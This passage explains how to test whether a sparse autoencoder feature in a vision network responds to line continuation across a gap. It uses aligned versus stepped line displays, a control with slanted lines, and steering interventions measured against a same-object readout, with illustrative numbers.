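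Each display has a horizontal row of seven patches. The middle one is blank, and each of the others contains a horizontal line 8 pixels long. The three lines on the left are all at the same height, either high in their patches or 6 pixels lower, and so are the three on the right. If the two sides match in height, the lines form one straight path across the gap. Otherwise, a step breaks the path.

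Let $r_{HL}$ be the feature's response at the blank patch when the left side is high and the right side is low, and similarly for the other three displays. The effect of alignment is

$$E = \frac{r_{HH} + r_{LL}}{2} - \frac{r_{HL} + r_{LH}}{2}.$$

Together, the two aligned displays contain the same left and right halves as the two stepped displays. If the feature's response were the sum of a response to the left half and a response to the right half, $E$ would be 0. A positive $E$ therefore means that the response depends on how the two halves are related.

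However, that relation might not be continuation. When both sides are high, the patches on either side of the gap also contain identical pictures, and attention often links similar patches. Rotating every line by 45 degrees about its own centre controls for this. The patches still match or differ as before, but the lines no longer follow the row, and people can hardly detect a path whose elements are slanted relative to it. The table shows how the results might look.

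| Lines | Both high | Both low | High, then low | Low, then high | $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the path | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Slanted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Similarity between the patches would explain about 0.10 of the effect, leaving 0.40 for continuation. The researcher should repeat the measurement at other positions, with vertical rows and with white lines on black. Steps of 2 and 4 pixels should produce smaller effects than a step of 6. If the researcher found the feature by searching the whole dictionary with displays like these, they should also test it on new displays, because about 32 of 32,000 features would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance.

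The intervention needs an output that could depend on the path. One option is a readout trained on photographs to judge, from the last layer, whether two patches are on the same object. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.60 that the two lines flanking the gap in an aligned display are on the same object. At the SAE feature's earlier layer, the researcher then adds enough of the feature's direction to the blank patch's vector to raise the feature by 0.25. In a separate run, the researcher lowers it by the same amount. Each change is half the difference that alignment made, so the feature should stay close to its normal range.

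If the probability rises to 0.68 in one run and falls to 0.48 in the other, half the difference is 0.10, which estimates the feature's effect. The average of the two runs is 0.58, so general damage may have lowered the probability by about 0.02. The researcher would then make changes of the same size along the directions of a hundred other features. If only a few of them shifted the probability by at least 0.10, the effect would be fairly specific. The readout's answers for pairs of patches away from the path should also stay the same.

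A feature that passed the display test but failed the intervention would carry information about the path that this readout doesn't depend on, perhaps because the network holds the same information at the patches with lines in them. If the feature passed both, the label "on a continuous path" would be justified for straight paths with one blank patch. Testing gaps of three and five patches would show how far the effect reaches, and people could judge the same displays for comparison.
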